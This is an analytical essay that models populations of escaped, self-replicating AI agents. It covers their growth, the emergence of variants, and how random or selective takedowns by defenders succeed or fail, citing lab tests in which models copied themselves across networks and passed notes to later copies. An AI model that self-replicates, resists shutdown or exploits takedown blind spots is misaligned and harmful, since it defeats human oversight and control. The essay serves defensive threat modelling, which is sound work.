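Most of the inputs to an estimate for escaped AI agents are assumptions, because nobody has observed a population of them. Published scenarios and laboratory tests of self-copying help to choose a few of the inputs.

### What published scenarios assume

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found no decisive barrier to escaped agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Fictional scenarios vary more. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI takes over a billion devices and survives an attempt to lock down the internet. In *AI and Leviathan*, several weaker agents leak out and spread like an early computer worm, and governments respond by restricting their networks. In *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, uncontrolled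 copying begins in mid-2026, with agents too weak to be a major concern. In reality, Sourbut knew of no full escape as of October 2026.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, replace such stories with a simple equation. In each round, an agent tries to add new agents and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost. The population then grows per round by

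r = κq − μ

If each success adds one agent (κ = 1), 60% of attempts succeed (q = 0.6), and 10% of agents are lost each round (μ = 0.1), the population grows by 50% per round. It shrinks whenever q is below μ/κ, regardless of its size.

### Whether the population would grow

Most of the evidence that escaped agents would multiply is about q. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, the success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports success rates above 80% in some scenarios for Anthropic's Claude Opus models. The study it covers, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), warns that copies spread across many places would have no single off switch.

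The largest models have to run in data centers, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down, but smaller models might not need data centers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report experiments at Anthropic with models small enough to run on cheap household devices. These models could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, completed all the steps. It reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

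The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are good reasons to expect a lower q outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, gave two other reasons for doubt, which were that agents lost track of long tasks and that they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. GLM-5.2's later success weakens the first reason but does not affect the second, because the machines in that experiment were open.

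None of these tests measured μ, because nobody was trying to remove the copies. A population with a high q could still shrink if defenders found agents quickly. The calculation below assumes growth, because a population that shrank from the start would soon disappear and leave little to estimate.

### The baseline

Suppose that 100 agents escape and the population grows by 50% per generation (r = 0.5). Beneficial variants have a 5% advantage (s = 0.05) and arise once per 100,000 copies per generation (U = 0.00001). When the population reaches 10,000, a takedown removes 99% of the copies at random. We also assume that agents fail independently, leave a Poisson-distributed number of successors and do not run out of hardware.

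Growth of 50% per generation is at least compatible with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that a population of small models would double within days. At that rate, doubling takes 1.7 generations. If doubling takes three days, a generation lasts a little under two days, and the population grows from 100 to 10,000 in 11.4 generations, or about 20 days.

An ordinary agent leaves 1.5 successors on average, and a carrier leaves 1.05 × 1.5 = 1.575. If growth continues, Haldane's equation gives a carrier's line a 63% chance of lasting and an ordinary agent's line a 58% chance.

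The expansion contains about (10,000 − 100)/0.5 = 19,800 agent-generations. The expected number of new variants that would establish is therefore

19,800 × U × 0.63 ≈ 12,400 × U

With U = 0.00001, the expected number is 0.12, so about 12% of such escapes would produce at least one. With exact copying, the expected number is zero. If agents edited themselves so often that U was 0.01, it would be about 124, and roughly 14% of the agents would carry a new variant by the time of the takedown.

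More than half of the new variants arise in the last two generations before the takedown, so most have only a few copies when the takedown happens. A variant present at the escape has more time to spread. If one of the 100 founders carries a variant with a 5% advantage, then by the odds formula its average share rises from 1% to 1.7% by the time the population reaches 10,000. That average includes the 37% of cases in which the variant dies out. When it survives, it has about 275 copies on average.

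A 5% advantage may be too low. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, the success rate for setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If each agent made one attempt per generation, setup was the only obstacle and no agent was lost, an agent with a 45% success rate would leave 1.45 successors on average, counting itself. An agent with an 84% success rate would leave 1.84, a 27% advantage.

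This result is an illustration and does not measure s, because setup is only one step in replication and the experiment did not put agents with good notes in competition with agents without them. If every agent inherited equally good notes, the whole population would grow faster and no variant would gain on the others. Still, the result shows that something an agent passes on can greatly change how well its copies perform. With s = 0.25, the founder's variant would reach 11% of the population instead of 1.7%.

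### A random takedown

The takedown leaves about 100 of the 10,000 agents. A variant with 100 copies has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of keeping at least one. It would need about 300 copies for a 95% chance.

A variant that keeps one copy through the takedown may still die out. If the survivors go back to growing by 50% per generation, a variant with 100 copies before the takedown has a 47% chance of founding a lasting line afterward. If defenders hold the surviving population at a constant size, the chance is 9%.

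New variants do worse, since most have far fewer than 100 copies. The expected number that would eventually establish falls from 0.12 to below 0.01. However, the takedown does not change a variant's expected share of the population, because it removes carriers and other agents with equal probability. A variant with 1.7% of the population before the takedown has 1.7% on average afterward.

The 63% figure holds only if each copy has an independent chance of being missed, so it would not apply to copies that shared a provider.

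### A takedown that spares one variant

Now suppose the defenders' method finds every ordinary agent but misses all 100 carriers of one variant. This again leaves 100 agents, but all of them carry the variant, compared with an average of one after the random takedown.

The difference matters most at the next takedown. The survivors of a random takedown are no harder to find than the agents that defenders removed, so the same method should work again. But it would remove no agents of the spared variant. The survivors could be back at 10,000 in about ten generations, and defenders would need a new method by then.

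A takedown can favor a variant even if it removes most of the variant's copies. If 100 of 10,000 agents carry the variant, and a takedown removes 90% of carriers but 99% of ordinary agents, ten carriers and 99 ordinary agents remain. The variant's share rises from 1% to about 9%. A variant with a 5% copying advantage would need 47 generations to increase the ratio of carriers to ordinary agents by the same factor of ten.

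For this to happen, the variant must exist when the takedown begins. If it also copies itself 5% faster, the baseline gives a 12% chance that the expansion has produced at least one such variant whose lineage will last. With U = 0.01, at least one is practically certain. The rescue formula also counts variants that arise during the decline, but a takedown completed within one generation leaves almost no time for any to arise.

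### An earlier takedown

If the takedown comes at 1,000 copies instead of 10,000, the expansion lasts 5.7 generations and contains 1,800 agent-generations. The expected number of successful new variants falls to 0.011, about a tenth of the baseline. The founder's variant reaches a 1.3% share instead of 1.7%, so acting early reduces the number of new variants much more than it limits the spread of variants already present.

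Acting early also makes a takedown more likely to end the population. If growth resumes, each surviving ordinary agent has a 58% chance of founding a lasting line. When each copy has a 1% chance of being missed, a takedown at 100 copies has a 56% chance of leaving no lasting line. That chance falls to 0.3% at 1,000 copies and is effectively zero at 10,000. A takedown at 1,000 copies would have the same 56% chance of success if each copy had only a 0.1% chance of being missed, so defenders who wait until the population is ten times larger have to cut the chance of missing each copy to a tenth.

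These figures assume that small populations grow as fast as large ones. Crawley and Tanaka argue that they may not, because agents that share discoveries can succeed more often as their numbers rise. Ecologists call a similar pattern in animals the Allee effect. If the effect is strong enough, a population shrinks when it is below a critical size and grows when it is above it.

In their illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and needs 20% to replace its losses. Each doubling of the population removes about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure, so success reaches 20% at a critical size of 463 agents. With these numbers, the 100 founders in the baseline would have died out without any takedown. If the population had somehow reached 10,000, a takedown that left 100 would start a decline that continued on its own, but one that reduced 100,000 agents to 1,000 would not.

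Selective removal could undo this benefit. If all the survivors carried a variant that raised the success rate of a 16-agent group from 10% to 15%, the critical size would fall to about 90, and a population of 100 survivors could grow again.

Crawley and Tanaka do not present their model as a precise prediction. The critical size depends on their assumption that one joint success lets every agent add new ones, which may not be true. If a success opened only a fixed number of machines, a larger population would gain fewer machines per agent, and there might be no critical size. They also point out that OpenAI's published data on groups of agents in cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Defenders therefore should not count on a small remnant dying out.

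### Which inputs matter most

Each row of the table changes only one part of the baseline. The second column gives the expected number of new variants that would establish if growth continued. The last two columns give the share held by the founder's variant, which starts at 1%. These shares are averages except in the last row, which applies only if the variant's line is still present.

| Run | New variants that would establish | Founder's variant before the takedown | Founder's variant after the takedown |
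|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Exact copying (U = 0) | 0 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Frequent edits (U = 0.01) | 124 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Larger advantage (s = 0.25) | 0.15 | 11% | 11% |
| Slower growth (r = 0.1) | 0.25 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Takedown at 1,000 copies | 0.011 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Takedown at 100,000 copies | 1.3 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Takedown removes 90% of carriers and 99% of others | 0.12 | 1.7% | 15% |
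| Takedown removes only non-carriers | 0.12 | 1.7% | 100% |

The number of new variants depends most on U, to which it is proportional. Plausible values of U range from zero for agents that copy their files exactly to 0.01 or more for agents that constantly rewrite their prompts. A fivefold increase in the advantage raises the number only from 0.12 to 0.15, because fast growth already keeps most lines from dying out.

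A variant's share depends most on whether the takedown treats it differently, and next on its advantage and the population's growth rate. Slower growth gives the variant a larger share because the population takes 48 generations instead of 11 to reach 10,000, which gives selection more time to act. Defenders who slowed the population's growth but still waited until it reached 10,000 would face more variants, and more common ones, than if they had not slowed it. Slowing growth helps only if defenders use the extra time to act while the population is smaller.

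The number of founders hardly affects the supply of new variants. With 1,000 founders instead of 100, the expected number falls from 0.12 to 0.11, because most agent-generations come near the end of the expansion. But a larger founding group is likely to include more versions that already differ, and some of these may copy themselves better or escape a takedown.

### Consequences for defenders

A single takedown mainly delays growth. If the population grows 50% per generation, removing 99% of agents sets it back by 11.4 generations, and removing 90% sets it back by 5.7. To keep an ordinary population from growing, defenders would have to remove a third of it every generation, on top of the losses already included in r.

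A variant with a 5% advantage raises the required removal rate to 37% per generation, and one with a 25% advantage raises it to 47%. If defenders removed 35% per generation, the ordinary population would shrink by 2.5% per generation while carriers of the 5% variant increased by 2.4%. The total would fall for a long time before the carriers became numerous enough to reverse the decline. Removing half of all agents in each generation would shrink the ordinary population and both variants.

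A selective takedown can increase a variant's share of the population as much in one generation as a copying advantage does in dozens, so defenders should check whether the survivors share a trait that the removed agents lacked before repeating the same method. A second method that relies on a different feature of the agents would be less likely to miss the same variant. If the first takedown was random, repeating it quickly is more useful than taking longer to find a new method, because the survivors are few and have had no time to multiply.

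Developers can also act before an escape. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists caps on population, resources and total spending among the measures an organization deploying agents can take, though it places rogue replication at the edge of what such an organization can address. Crawley and Tanaka propose increasing the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measuring at each step how the agents' ability to add new agents changes. They would repeat this for every new generation of models, because a more capable model may need fewer agents to take off.

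### What to measure

Lineage records, which identify the agent that started each copy, would improve the estimate most. They give the number of successors per agent, how unevenly agents copy themselves and how long a generation lasts. They also give U and s when combined with a record of what each copy inherited. An assessor can collect lineage records in an isolated test if the test continues past the first copy. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such a test, in which an agent must deploy copies across a network of machines and the assessors check whether a copy can do the same task.

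Copy counts show whether the population is growing and what fraction a takedown missed. Investigators should count agents separately for each provider to detect shared failures. They also need several counts after the takedown, because a single low count does not show whether the survivors are recovering. If some agents are hidden, a takedown is likely to distort the counts by removing the most visible agents first.

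To learn whether a takedown was selective, investigators need to compare the prompts, memories and code of agents from before and after it, so they should keep inactive copies of some of the agents they remove. Suppose a variant made up 1% of the population before the takedown and investigators examine 50 survivors. If the takedown was random, three or more of the 50 would carry the variant only about 1% of the time. If carriers were ten times as likely to survive, this would happen about 85% of the time.

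An investigator who compared hundreds of inherited differences would find a few that passed this test by luck. Others would pass because they occurred in the same agents as the difference that mattered. The investigator could find out which difference protected the agents by restoring inactive copies in an isolated environment and testing the takedown method on them with and without each difference.
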